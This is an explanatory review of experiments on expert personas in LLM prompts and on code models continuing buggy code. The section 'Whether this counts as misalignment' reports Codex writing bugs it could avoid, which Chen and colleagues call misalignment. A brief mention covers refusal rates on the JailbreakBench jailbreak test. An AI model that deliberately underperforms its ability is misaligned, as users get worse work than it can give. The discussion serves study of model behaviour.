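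Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss in accuracy. They wrote 12 personas, eight of them experts matched to kinds of task, and tested them on small post-trained models. In their main MMLU comparison, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version of the persona and 66.3% with the longest. The next table gives results for three models. The "average persona" columns show the mean over all 12 personas, which helps control for the effect of adding any role at all. For the MT-Bench scores, another language model rated written answers from 1 to 10.

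| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, average persona | MMLU, matching expert | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, average persona | MT-Bench, matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 66.9 | 69.0 | 7.56 | 7.61 | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 8.74 | 7.36 | 7.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 49.1 | 46.3 | 7.23 | 7.42 | 7.46 |

Llama's 22-point loss with a matching expert persona probably exaggerates the damage to its knowledge. Its score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Losing knowledge alone would not make a model do worse than chance. The persona may have changed the form of the replies so that the scoring program could no longer identify the answers. The Llama models in Zheng and colleagues' test, which had to reply with only a number, showed no comparable drop.

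The smaller losses on Qwen and Mistral are harder to dismiss. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. They didn't test this mechanism directly, but it would explain why longer personas do more harm.

### Depth, clarity and ratings

A persona changes how an answer is written more reliably than whether it is right. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a model had to write an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report. Without a persona, the email was a plain request and scored 7 out of 10. With a writing persona, it had a subject line, a polite greeting and a numbered list of points to comment on, and it scored 9. The second email is more useful, but the model could already write subject lines without the persona.

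On MT-Bench, long expert personas raised the ratings in five of eight categories, including science (+0.60) and extracting information from text (+0.65). The coding rating fell by 0.65, but the uncertainties for the two coding scores, 0.58 and 1.0, are about as large as the difference between them, so the drop could be due to chance. Personas whose expertise matched the category were never rated much higher than the average persona.

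Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, rated several qualities separately. They wrote 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, and had GPT-4o mini answer each one under four conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six scales without knowing which condition produced them. Three of the conditions show the pattern:

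| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| Generic expert, such as "You are an expert economist" | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, selected for the question from a list of 38 | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

A detailed role raised depth by 0.29 and lowered clarity by 0.35, while accuracy barely changed. The changes in depth and clarity largely cancel out in the average score. Some loss of clarity is unsurprising, because Xiao and colleagues designed the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology. But the generic expert role also made answers less clear, so that wording isn't the only cause.

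Which prompt was better depended on what the user needed. The detailed role raised the average score by 0.03 on questions that asked for advice, for example about chest pain, but lowered it by 0.12 on questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. Answers with a detailed role were longer and contained more warnings, which can be useful to someone with chest pain but make a simple explanation harder to follow. The comparison relies on one small answering model and one automatic judge, and a judge may give higher scores to answers that use professional vocabulary without having more depth.

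Ji and colleagues tested larger and more recent models on requests based on real conversations. They collected requests in which a user had given a chatbot a role, and wrote one version of each with the role and one without. A simulated user then extended each conversation to a total of three to five turns. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the eight models tested, graded the answers against a checklist written from the version without a role. The next table shows how much a role changed the results for six of the models, in percentage points of each scale.

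| Model | Expert depth | Complete and usable procedure | All exact instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |

The gain in depth can be large. One prompt was a request for a method of detecting and preventing sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, with Python examples. Adding "as a data scientist" led the model to account for how rare septic patients were in the data and to distinguish between treatments for the two injuries. The response's depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

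The four Qwen models gained the most under a Qwen judge, so the judge may have been biased. Ji and colleagues therefore had Gemini, GPT and Claude models grade 200 pairs, and the effects on depth and procedure remained positive. Three human graders also agreed well with the original judge on depth, and the gain remained after correcting for answer length. But the score for factual correctness rose or fell depending on the judge, so the experiment provides no reliable evidence of better accuracy.

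### Exact instructions and invented details

The last column of the table should concern anyone who uses expert prompts in software. Ji and colleagues included rules that a program could check, such as a word count, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase, in both versions of each request. Every model followed the full set of rules less often when given a role, with drops of 17 to 30 points. The odds of following all the rules fell by a factor of eight, and correcting for length didn't change this. Compliance fell more for rules about the content of the answer than for rules about its outer structure.

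This is a very large effect for such a small addition to a prompt, and it would be good to see another group reproduce it. It resembles the behaviour of Cui and colleagues' tagged model, which, under a "[high]" label, wrote better-looking function names instead of the name the prompt required. In both cases, the model's tendency towards an expert style conflicted with what the user had specified.

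This result is compatible with Hu and colleagues' report that expert personas help models follow a format, despite the apparent conflict. Their evidence comes from a judge who gives higher ratings to answers that look well organised, while the other experiment checked fixed rules, such as whether an answer had eight sentences. An expert persona can make a document look more professional and also cause it to break its required template.

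Roles also give a model more opportunities to invent details. Ji and colleagues examined 321 answers in which the largest Qwen model, given a role, stated unsupported details. About a third of these failures involved statistics, and a quarter involved named people, institutions or other entities. Overall, roles changed scores only slightly, by between −2.5 and +0.9 points on their scale, and the decrease disappeared after correction for length. Longer answers contain more claims that can be unfounded, so asking for an expert answer of the same length as before may avoid most of this problem.

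### Whether post-training makes the effect smaller

The results fit the prediction about accuracy. The clearest gains were in base models, with 7 points for StarCoder and about 3 for Cui and colleagues' untagged model. The post-trained models in the tests by Zheng and Hu did no better, or did worse, on factual questions.

The comparison is weak, however, because the base models wrote programs and solved problems, while the post-trained models mostly chose between options. An expert prompt could also have helped the base models more by clarifying the task, since a post-trained assistant already rarely answers a request for a translation with another French sentence. Isolating the effect of post-training would require running the same prefix on a base model and its post-trained version, on the same programming problems, and counting empty answers separately from wrong ones.

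Personas still affect models after post-training. Hu and colleagues ranked their models by how strongly developers had trained them to obey system messages. The more obedient models lost more accuracy on MMLU but also gained more from a "Safety Monitor" persona. In the main comparison, that persona raised the share of harmful requests refused on JailbreakBench, a test of attempts to get around safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. Post-training teaches models to refuse, and a prompt can strengthen that behavior considerably. But a job title doesn't add knowledge of chemistry or law, which comes mostly from pretraining.

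Two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning behaved differently again. Almost any persona raised their ratings for reasoning, coding and science, and a relevant expert persona helped hardly more than an irrelevant one. Hu and colleagues conclude that a longer prompt triggers the kind of reasoning these models were trained to produce. If so, a paragraph of neutral text might work as well as a claim of expertise.

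### Using a persona only where it helps

Personas help some tasks and harm others. Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM that switches them on selectively. The model writes its own practice questions, answers each with and without a persona, and compares the two answers twice, in opposite orders. It keeps the persona's answer only if it wins both times. PRISM then trains a small set of additional parameters to produce such answers without a persona in the prompt, and a gate to select when to use those parameters.

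For Qwen2.5 7B, the gate used them on about 6% of MMLU questions and on 73% to 78% of the questions in the safety tests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the average MT-Bench rating rose from 7.56 to 7.76. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy also stayed the same and the rating rose from 7.23 to 7.76.

The gate succeeded where Zheng and colleagues' search had failed because it only has to identify the kind of request, such as a factual question or a piece of writing. That is easier than finding which of 162 roles would happen to lead to the right option on a particular question. A user can also decide by the kind of request, adding a persona when asking for advice or a professional document and leaving it out of factual questions.

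### When the user seems uneducated

Signs of low quality in a prompt could unintentionally have the opposite effect. On web pages, questions full of spelling mistakes may get worse answers on average than carefully written ones. A base model that has learned this pattern would answer a misspelled question less accurately, even if it could answer a carefully written version correctly. Perez and colleagues reported a related effect in 2022, in which models gave worse answers to users who seemed less educated.

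Post-training could reduce this effect by rewarding correct answers regardless of who is asking. It could also create the effect if raters prefer answers that agree with their own beliefs, because a model may then learn to guess a user's beliefs from their writing and repeat them, including the false ones.

A simply worded answer can still be correct, so a test has to separate simplicity from error. Multiple-choice questions do this well if one of the wrong options is a popular misconception. The tester would vary how the prompt introduces the user and compare the model's accuracy. Stated education and spelling should vary separately, since people with any level of education can write well or carelessly.

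Half of Zheng and colleagues' prompts told the model who it was talking to, and these did slightly better than the other half, which gave the model a role. Their list of roles includes both a professor and a janitor, but they compared roles by type, gender and subject, not by level of education. They released their data, so other researchers could check whether the models answered less accurately when told they were talking to someone whose job requires little schooling.

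### How to try an expert prompt

A user who wants to know whether an expert prompt helps with a particular task can find out as follows:

1. Decide which quality matters, and measure accuracy, depth, clarity and obedience to exact instructions separately. Use a program or an answer key wherever possible, because a judge may reward a professional tone.
2. Write a plain prompt that states the task and the form of the answer precisely. Much of the apparent gain in the translation test came from comparing the expert prompt with an unclear one.
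3. Add a short matching expert to this prompt, such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer", and keep everything else the same. Test a longer description separately.
4. Prepare a control with an irrelevant role of the same length. If it works as well as the expert, the claim of expertise is not what helped.
5. For a base model, also try a claim about the answer, such as a heading that announces a correct solution. Use wording that would naturally appear above good answers in the training text, and avoid absurd claims of ability.
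6. Run every prompt on the same questions. Count empty replies and replies in the wrong format separately from wrong answers, and compare the lengths of the answers.
7. Choose the best prompt on one set of questions and measure its gain on another.
8. Keep the persona only for the kinds of request where it helped, and repeat the test after changing the model.

Small gains require many questions. If two prompts give different results on a share d of the questions and the difference in accuracy is δ, the number of questions needed to put the difference two standard errors above zero is

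n = 4 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 1,000 questions if the results differ on 10% of them. A user with only 50 questions can detect a persona that breaks the required format, but not one that makes the answers slightly more accurate.

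## Giving a code model buggy code to continue

Spelling mistakes in a question only weakly predict the quality of the answer, but bugs are a better predictor of the quality of the code that follows, because the same programmer often wrote the lines before and after them. Someone who has just made several mistakes is likely to make more, so a model trained to predict code should write worse code after buggy code, even when it can write better.

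Buggy context can make a model's code worse in two ways, which need separate tests. In the first case, the model writes a new function in a file where other, unrelated functions contain bugs. It could still write the new function correctly, so any loss comes from how it responds to the context. In the second case, the model finishes a program that already contains a bug. The continuation that would normally be right then completes a wrong program, so even a model that inferred nothing about quality from the bug would do badly.

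### New functions after buggy ones

The best-known test of imitation is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). The paper introduced the HumanEval benchmark and Codex, a family of GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters that OpenAI trained further on 159 GB of Python from GitHub. The largest model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt.

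To study buggy context, they took 30 of the problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each. Typical bugs were an off-by-one count or a single wrong character. One function should have put the letters of each word in alphabetical order, but a wrong variable name made it sort the letters of the whole sentence. Code like this runs without an error message but returns a wrong answer.

They then had Codex models of several sizes solve 158 HumanEval problems with three kinds of prompt:

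- The problem alone.
- Three other problems with correct solutions, followed by the problem.
- Three other problems with subtly buggy solutions, followed by the problem.

The three examples never included the new problem. Some prompts also had a comment before the new problem with the instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

The models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The comment helped a little but did not close the gap. The models also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. Correct examples may help partly by showing the expected format, but the buggy examples show the same format, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the bugs fairly well.

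Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. Suppose half of the training code comes from careful programmers, who get 90% of functions right, and half from careless ones, who get 40% right. With no examples in the prompt, an ideal predictor would write a correct function 65% of the time. Three correct functions multiply the odds that the programmer is careful by (0.9/0.4)³ = 11.4, which raises the rate to 86%. Three buggy functions divide those odds by 216, which lowers the rate to 40%.

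These invented rates apply only to problems the model can solve. A small model that can solve 20% of the problems would score 17% after correct code and 8% after buggy code, a gap of 9 points. A large model that can solve 80% would score 69% and 32%, a gap of 37 points. The gap quadruples although both models respond to the context in the same way, so a growing gap in points doesn't prove that larger models imitate bugs more strongly. Larger models might do so, since a model has to recognise a subtle bug before it can respond to it, but the ratio of the two scores would be better evidence.

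*Inverse Scaling* (2023), which collects tasks on which larger language models do worse, interprets the Codex result similarly, noting that absolute accuracy after buggy code still rose with model size. A programmer with a buggy file would still have done best with the largest Codex model, even though that model fell furthest short of what it could do.

### Whether this counts as misalignment

Chen and colleagues conclude that they have found misalignment. They define a model as misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can distinguish situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B. Under this definition, a model that cannot produce A is incompetent rather than misaligned.

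The same model wrote fewer bugs after correct examples, which supports the claim of ability. The evidence that the model can distinguish the two situations is weaker. The comment made the user's wish explicit, and the paper assumes that a little further training would easily teach a model to detect such a comment, but that training was not carried out.

They also admit that it is unclear how far one can speak of intent in a model like Codex, but the result doesn't depend on intent. A system trained to imitate its training data will produce bugs when bugs are likely to come next, even if it has no aim of writing them. From this they predict that a model will continue confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, and will add some flaws even after fairly good code. More training on the same objective may improve the imitation without making the model more useful, and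 they expect the problem to persist or grow with scale.

Chen and colleagues think little of the drop in performance comes from buggy examples being unfamiliar to the model, because GitHub is full of poor code and they chose common bugs. If the examples were unfamiliar, the model might be unable to write good code after them, since any strange input can make a model perform badly.

That is a reasonable answer for each bug on its own, but three well-documented functions in a row, each with one subtle mistake, may be rarer. A control with correct but equally unusual code, such as code with odd variable names, would have measured how much unfamiliarity alone reduces performance. Changing the model's activations, as Karvonen did with the chess model, would show how much ability remains after a buggy prompt.

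The weak effect of the comment is easier to explain. Nobody had trained Codex to follow instructions, and probably few files on GitHub contain such a comment followed by a sudden improvement in the code. The buggy examples also counteract even a helpful comment. In the invented example, a comment that multiplied the odds of a careful programmer by eight would still leave them at 1 to 27 after three bugs, and would raise the success rate only from 40% to 42%. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence in a real model's context accumulates more slowly than this multiplication implies, so three bugs probably reduce the odds by less than a factor of 216.

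A quality tag also competes with any buggy code in the prompt for influence over the output. Chen and colleagues suggest labelling the pretraining data by code quality and then prompting with the high-quality label, following *CTRL*. AlphaCode later used correctness tags in a similar way. A tag of moderate strength could improve code in an ordinary file and still have little effect in a file with many visible bugs.

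### Finishing a program that contains a bug

The loss is far larger when the bug is in the program the model has to finish. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, built two test sets to measure this loss.

Buggy-HumanEval contains 1,896 unfinished programs with one artificial bug each. They come from reference solutions to 107 HumanEval problems, in which one operator was replaced with its opposite, such as plus with minus. A change was kept only if it made the complete program fail a test, and the program was then cut off somewhere after the change.

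Buggy-FixEval contains 292 examples of real bugs from programming contests in which someone submitted a wrong program and later a correct one. The model receives the first half of the wrong program. Dinh and colleagues kept only pairs of programs whose first halves differ by fewer than 20 characters, so that the difference is probably a correction and not a new approach.

For both sets, they also tested each model on the correct version of the same unfinished program and on the problem without the partial solution. The next table shows pass@1 in percent.

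| Model | HumanEval, clean | HumanEval, buggy | HumanEval, no code | FixEval, clean | FixEval, buggy | FixEval, no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 27.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| CodeGen 2B | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 37.8 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| CodeGen 16B | 68.9 | 4.4 | 20.2 | 49.4 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
| InCoder 1B | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 24.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| InCoder 6B | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 32.3 | 1.8 | 6.4 |

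For the four smaller models, one flipped operator reduced pass@1 from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. Part of this drop occurs because a correct beginning already contains some of the solution. But every model also did worse with a buggy beginning than with none (the column without code).

### How much of this is imitation

On buggy-HumanEval, most of this collapse occurs because the model continues the code as if the operator were correct, rather than because bad code leads to more bad code. In 90% of the examples that Dinh and colleagues examined for the two-billion-parameter CodeGen model, the model's most frequent continuation was the same with or without the bug.

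One program must check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. It goes through all pairs, and the reference solution avoids comparing a number with itself by requiring the two positions to differ. The buggy version requires them to be equal. The model usually continued by calculating the distance and comparing it with the threshold. That continuation would be correct with the original condition, but with the changed one, the program compares each number only with itself.

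A model could still complete the buggy code correctly. In one successful sample, the model made the program skip to the next pair when the positions were equal, which turned the wrong condition into a useful one. In other cases, a model could ignore the faulty part or define the whole function again below it. But few programmers write code like that, so a model that imitates common code will rarely produce it.

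To judge the models' continuations separately from the buggy beginning they were written for, Dinh and colleagues attached the continuations to the correct beginning.

| Beginning that the model saw | Beginning used in the test | HumanEval, 2B | HumanEval, 350M | FixEval, 2B | FixEval, 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 54.9 | 43.0 | 37.8 | 27.6 |
| Buggy | Buggy | 3.1 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
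| Buggy | Clean | 40.8 | 31.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

On HumanEval, repairing the operator afterwards restored about three quarters of the original success rate, so the continuations were mostly good code that failed because of the earlier bug. If the models had been imitating a careless author, they would have made new mistakes, which would have remained after the repair. For the larger of the two models, imitation of low quality can explain at most the 14 points that the repair did not restore. It probably explains less, because some continuations may have worked around the bug and would fail once it was gone.

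On FixEval, the same repair had almost no effect. The models may have imitated the style of a failed submission or adapted to its logic. The two halves can also be hard to swap, for example because they use different variable names or are cut at different points in the program. The experiment can't show which of these causes was responsible. In 25 of the 292 examples, the given half already prints a wrong answer on some input, so no continuation can make the program correct.

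The flipped operator is also very weak evidence of a careless author, because it is one character in an otherwise competent solution with a clear description. In the Codex experiment, the model saw three complete functions with a bug in each. That experiment is therefore much better evidence of imitation, even though the buggy-HumanEval results are far more striking.

### Removing or repairing the bug

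Dinh and colleagues tried three remedies. The first deletes the partial code, so the model starts again from the problem description. The second lets the model finish the program and then passes it to RealiT, a separate program-repair model. The third repairs the partial code before the model continues it, by finding the most suspicious line and having a model write a replacement.

The search for a suspicious line uses the code model's own predictions. For each token x in the existing code, the program calculates

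suspicion(x) = P(most likely token) − P(x)

with both probabilities based on the code before x. In the program with the wrong condition, the model gave the operator that was there a probability of 0.01 and its opposite 0.95, so the suspicion score was 0.94. The line containing the highest score is the one to replace. This found the right line in about 82% of cases on buggy-HumanEval and 53% on buggy-FixEval.

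An ordinary code model's predictions thus contain a good deal of information about where the bug is. Plain completion uses little of it, because the model cannot change the existing line and predicts only what comes next.

The next table gives pass@1 for the two-billion-parameter model, including the cost of using each remedy on code that had no bug.

| Method | HumanEval, buggy | HumanEval, clean | FixEval, buggy | FixEval, clean |
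|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the code as it is | 3.1 | 54.9 | 4.3 | 37.8 |
| Delete the partial code | 9.3 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Repair a line, then complete | 24.9 | 49.6 | 7.2 | 37.0 |
| Complete, then repair the program | 23.6 | 27.7 | 4.7 | 19.4 |

All three remedies improved on plain completion for this model, but none came near the result with bug-free starting code. RealiT suits the artificial bugs particularly well because its developers designed it for mistakes such as a wrong operator. It helped little with real bugs, for which deleting the code worked best. Giving the program the line that contained the flipped operator raised the score on buggy-HumanEval only from 24.9% to 29.6%, so writing the right replacement was a bigger obstacle than finding the line.

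Whether a remedy is worth using depends on the share of beginnings that contain a bug, b. On HumanEval, plain completion has a success rate of 54.9 × (1 − b) + 3.1 × b percent, and repairing a line first has a success rate of 49.6 × (1 − b) + 24.9 × b percent. Repairing a line first therefore does better than plain completion when b is above 20%. On FixEval the threshold is about 22%. Repairing the program after completion would help on HumanEval only if b were above 57%, because it damages many programs that were already correct.

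For FixEval, rewriting does little harm to clean code if the developer sets a high threshold. At 0.9, the program rewrites a line only if the suspicion is very high, and the success rate on clean code falls by less than a percentage point. At 0.3, that rate falls from 37.8% to 14.6%, with no gain on buggy code.

### Lines that programmers once got wrong

A code model can also write a bug after correct code, if programmers tend to make a mistake at that point. Two experiments measured this with historical bugs. In both, the prompt stops just before the line that was once wrong, so the results reflect the model's tendency to reproduce a bug and provide little evidence about how a bug in the prompt affects what the model writes.

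In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. They gave seven models the code before each buggy line, had them write the next line, and compared that line with the original buggy line and its fix. As a control, the models completed the same number of ordinary lines with similar structure.

| Model | Exactly the corrected line | Exactly the historical bug | Ordinary code, exactly the right line |
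|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 27.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9% | 16.7% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 10.8% | 29.9% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 10.4% | 7.7% | 26.0% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 5.7% | 4.9% | 15.6% |

GPT-4 wrote the corrected version of a bug-prone line in 12.27% of cases, and the right line of ordinary code in 29.85%. More than half of this gap comes from lines that matched the bug. Programmers wrote both a buggy and a corrected version of each bug-prone line, and GPT-4 reproduced one or the other in 23.1% of cases, but only the corrected version counts as correct.

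GPT-4o, by contrast, reproduced one of the two versions in 55.5% of cases, well above its 33.5% on ordinary code. Since Defects4J is a widely used public benchmark, both versions may have appeared many times in the training data. The model seems to have memorized that part of the file and produced each version about equally often.

When Guo and colleagues also counted lines that were only similar to one version, the models produced an average of 151 lines that matched or resembled the correction and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. They report that 44.44% of the lines in the second group were identical to the historical bug, but pooling their counts for the individual models gives 39.8%. GPT-4o's share was much higher, at 82.6%.

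The study compares lines as text because a single line can't be run without the rest of its program. A correct line written differently can therefore count as a failure or even as close to the bug. Human raters agreed with the classification in 84% of a sample, which makes the broad pattern credible. The pattern also held on a newer set of bugs from 2021 to 2023.

Choosing among several samples did not help much. Guo and colleagues took a vote among the samples, but voting can't remove a mistake when it is the most common answer. They also asked the model to pick the best sample and trained a separate model to choose. Of the lines that resembled either the buggy or the correct version, about half still resembled the buggy one.

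### Bugs and fixes in the training data

A natural explanation is that the model saw the bug more often than its correction. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tested this with models whose main source of training code is public. They took 16,899 single-statement bugs from Java projects and searched for the buggy and corrected versions in The Stack v2, a very large collection of code.

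| Version found in the training code | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 67% |
| Both | 13% |
| Only the correction | 14% |
| Only the bug | 7% |

Corrections were thus more common than bugs. The models nevertheless reproduced the buggy line much more often than the corrected one, whichever version had been in the data. This tendency increased most when the data contained only the bug, and including only the correction helped little. The results were about the same for StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

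According to Al-Kaswan and colleagues, Jesse and colleagues had already found the same preference in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), where a model was almost twice as likely to write the buggy version of such a line as the corrected one.

Memory of specific bugs can't fully explain the preference, since it also appeared where the search found neither version. The way researchers collect these bugs may explain much of the rest. Every line in the set is one that a programmer got wrong and that stayed in the code long enough to need a correction. Such a set contains many places where the wrong line looks natural, and a model that imitates programmers well will also give that line a high probability. The two-to-one ratio therefore applies to lines chosen because someone made a mistake there, and doesn't mean that two thirds of a model's code is wrong.

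The preference also depended on how Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured it. Besides sampling, they calculated how probable each version was under the model. One measure compares the least probable token in each line and counts the line where that token is more probable as the preferred one. By this measure, the models preferred the correction in 68% to 79% of pairs, whatever had been in their training data. Results were more mixed for perplexity, which averages over all tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model, the correction had lower perplexity in 62% of pairs when only the correction had been in the data, and in 44% when only the bug had been.

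Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to prefer the correction but lose this preference in sampling. Differences in length could also explain the result. How often a line appears in samples depends on the product of its token probabilities, which is not among their measures. Suppose the buggy line has five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and the correction has eight with a probability of 0.55 each. The correction has the higher average and minimum token probability. But the probability of the whole buggy line is 0.5⁵ = 3.1%, against 0.55⁸ = 0.8% for the correction, so the bug appears almost four times as often. Corrections that add a missing check would often have this disadvantage because they are longer.

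The models' preference also depended on the kind of bug. For operators between two values, they usually favoured the correct version even if they had seen only the wrong one in training. For wrong numbers, their preference shifted towards whichever version was in the training data. For operators on a single value, such as a minus sign or a "not", they favoured the bug even if they had seen only the correction, although there were few such pairs.

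### A model's own mistakes as context

When a model writes a long program, most of its context is soon code it wrote itself. A bug in that code can make further bugs more likely, so quality can decline over a long task even if the user introduced no bugs.

Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models long sequences of simple steps, along with the plan and all the knowledge required, so the models only had to carry out each step correctly. Models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, largely avoided the effect.

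This fits the Codex result and suggests a limit to it. A reasoning model can work out each step from scratch instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. Its training also usually rewards correct final answers, whatever came before them, while pretraining rewards likely continuations. Either difference could explain the improvement. But the tasks were much simpler than programming, so we can't assume that a reasoning model would be equally unaffected by a repository with thousands of lines of poor code.

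Coding agents, which read files, edit them and run programs over many steps, have further advantages over the models in the older experiments. An agent can change the faulty line, whereas Dinh and colleagues' models could only add to it. It can also run the tests and discover that the program is wrong. These abilities help more with bugs that tests reveal than with poor code that passes the tests, such as code that doesn't check its input. A request to follow the repository's conventions may even encourage an agent to copy such code.

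### Working with code that may contain bugs

The experiments support a few precautions for anyone who uses a code model on an imperfect program:

1. Run the existing tests before asking for new code, and repair what fails. This removes the bug itself as well as any hint that it gives about the author.
2. Leave out faulty functions that the new code doesn't need. If the new code has to call one of them, a description of its inputs and outputs can stand in for the faulty body.
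3. If the bug may be in the unfinished function, ask for the whole function again and allow changes to the existing lines. With real bugs, starting again worked better than continuing for every model that Dinh and colleagues tested.
4. Change clean-looking code only when there is good reason to suspect it. Automatic repair can break more programs than it saves when bugs are rare.
5. Ask for correct code explicitly, but don't rely on the request. It helped Codex only a little, and its effect on a newer model needs its own test.
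6. Test the finished program, including the parts that were there before.

A developer can measure the effect on a particular model by giving it the same new tasks in several contexts: a correct file, the same file with bugs in unrelated functions, a correct file in an equally unusual style, and no file at all. The difference in results between the correct and buggy files is the total effect of the bugs. The results with the unusual file show how much of that effect could come from unfamiliarity. Bugs in the unfinished function need a separate test, in which the developer repairs the original bug after the model finishes and runs the program again. If the program now passes, the new code was good and the model had only failed to deal with the old bug.

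If the results differ between two contexts on 30% of the tasks, about 116 tasks are enough for a 10-point difference to be two standard errors above zero. A developer testing a coding agent should also record whether the agent fixed the old bugs before writing the new code, because fixing them changes its context.
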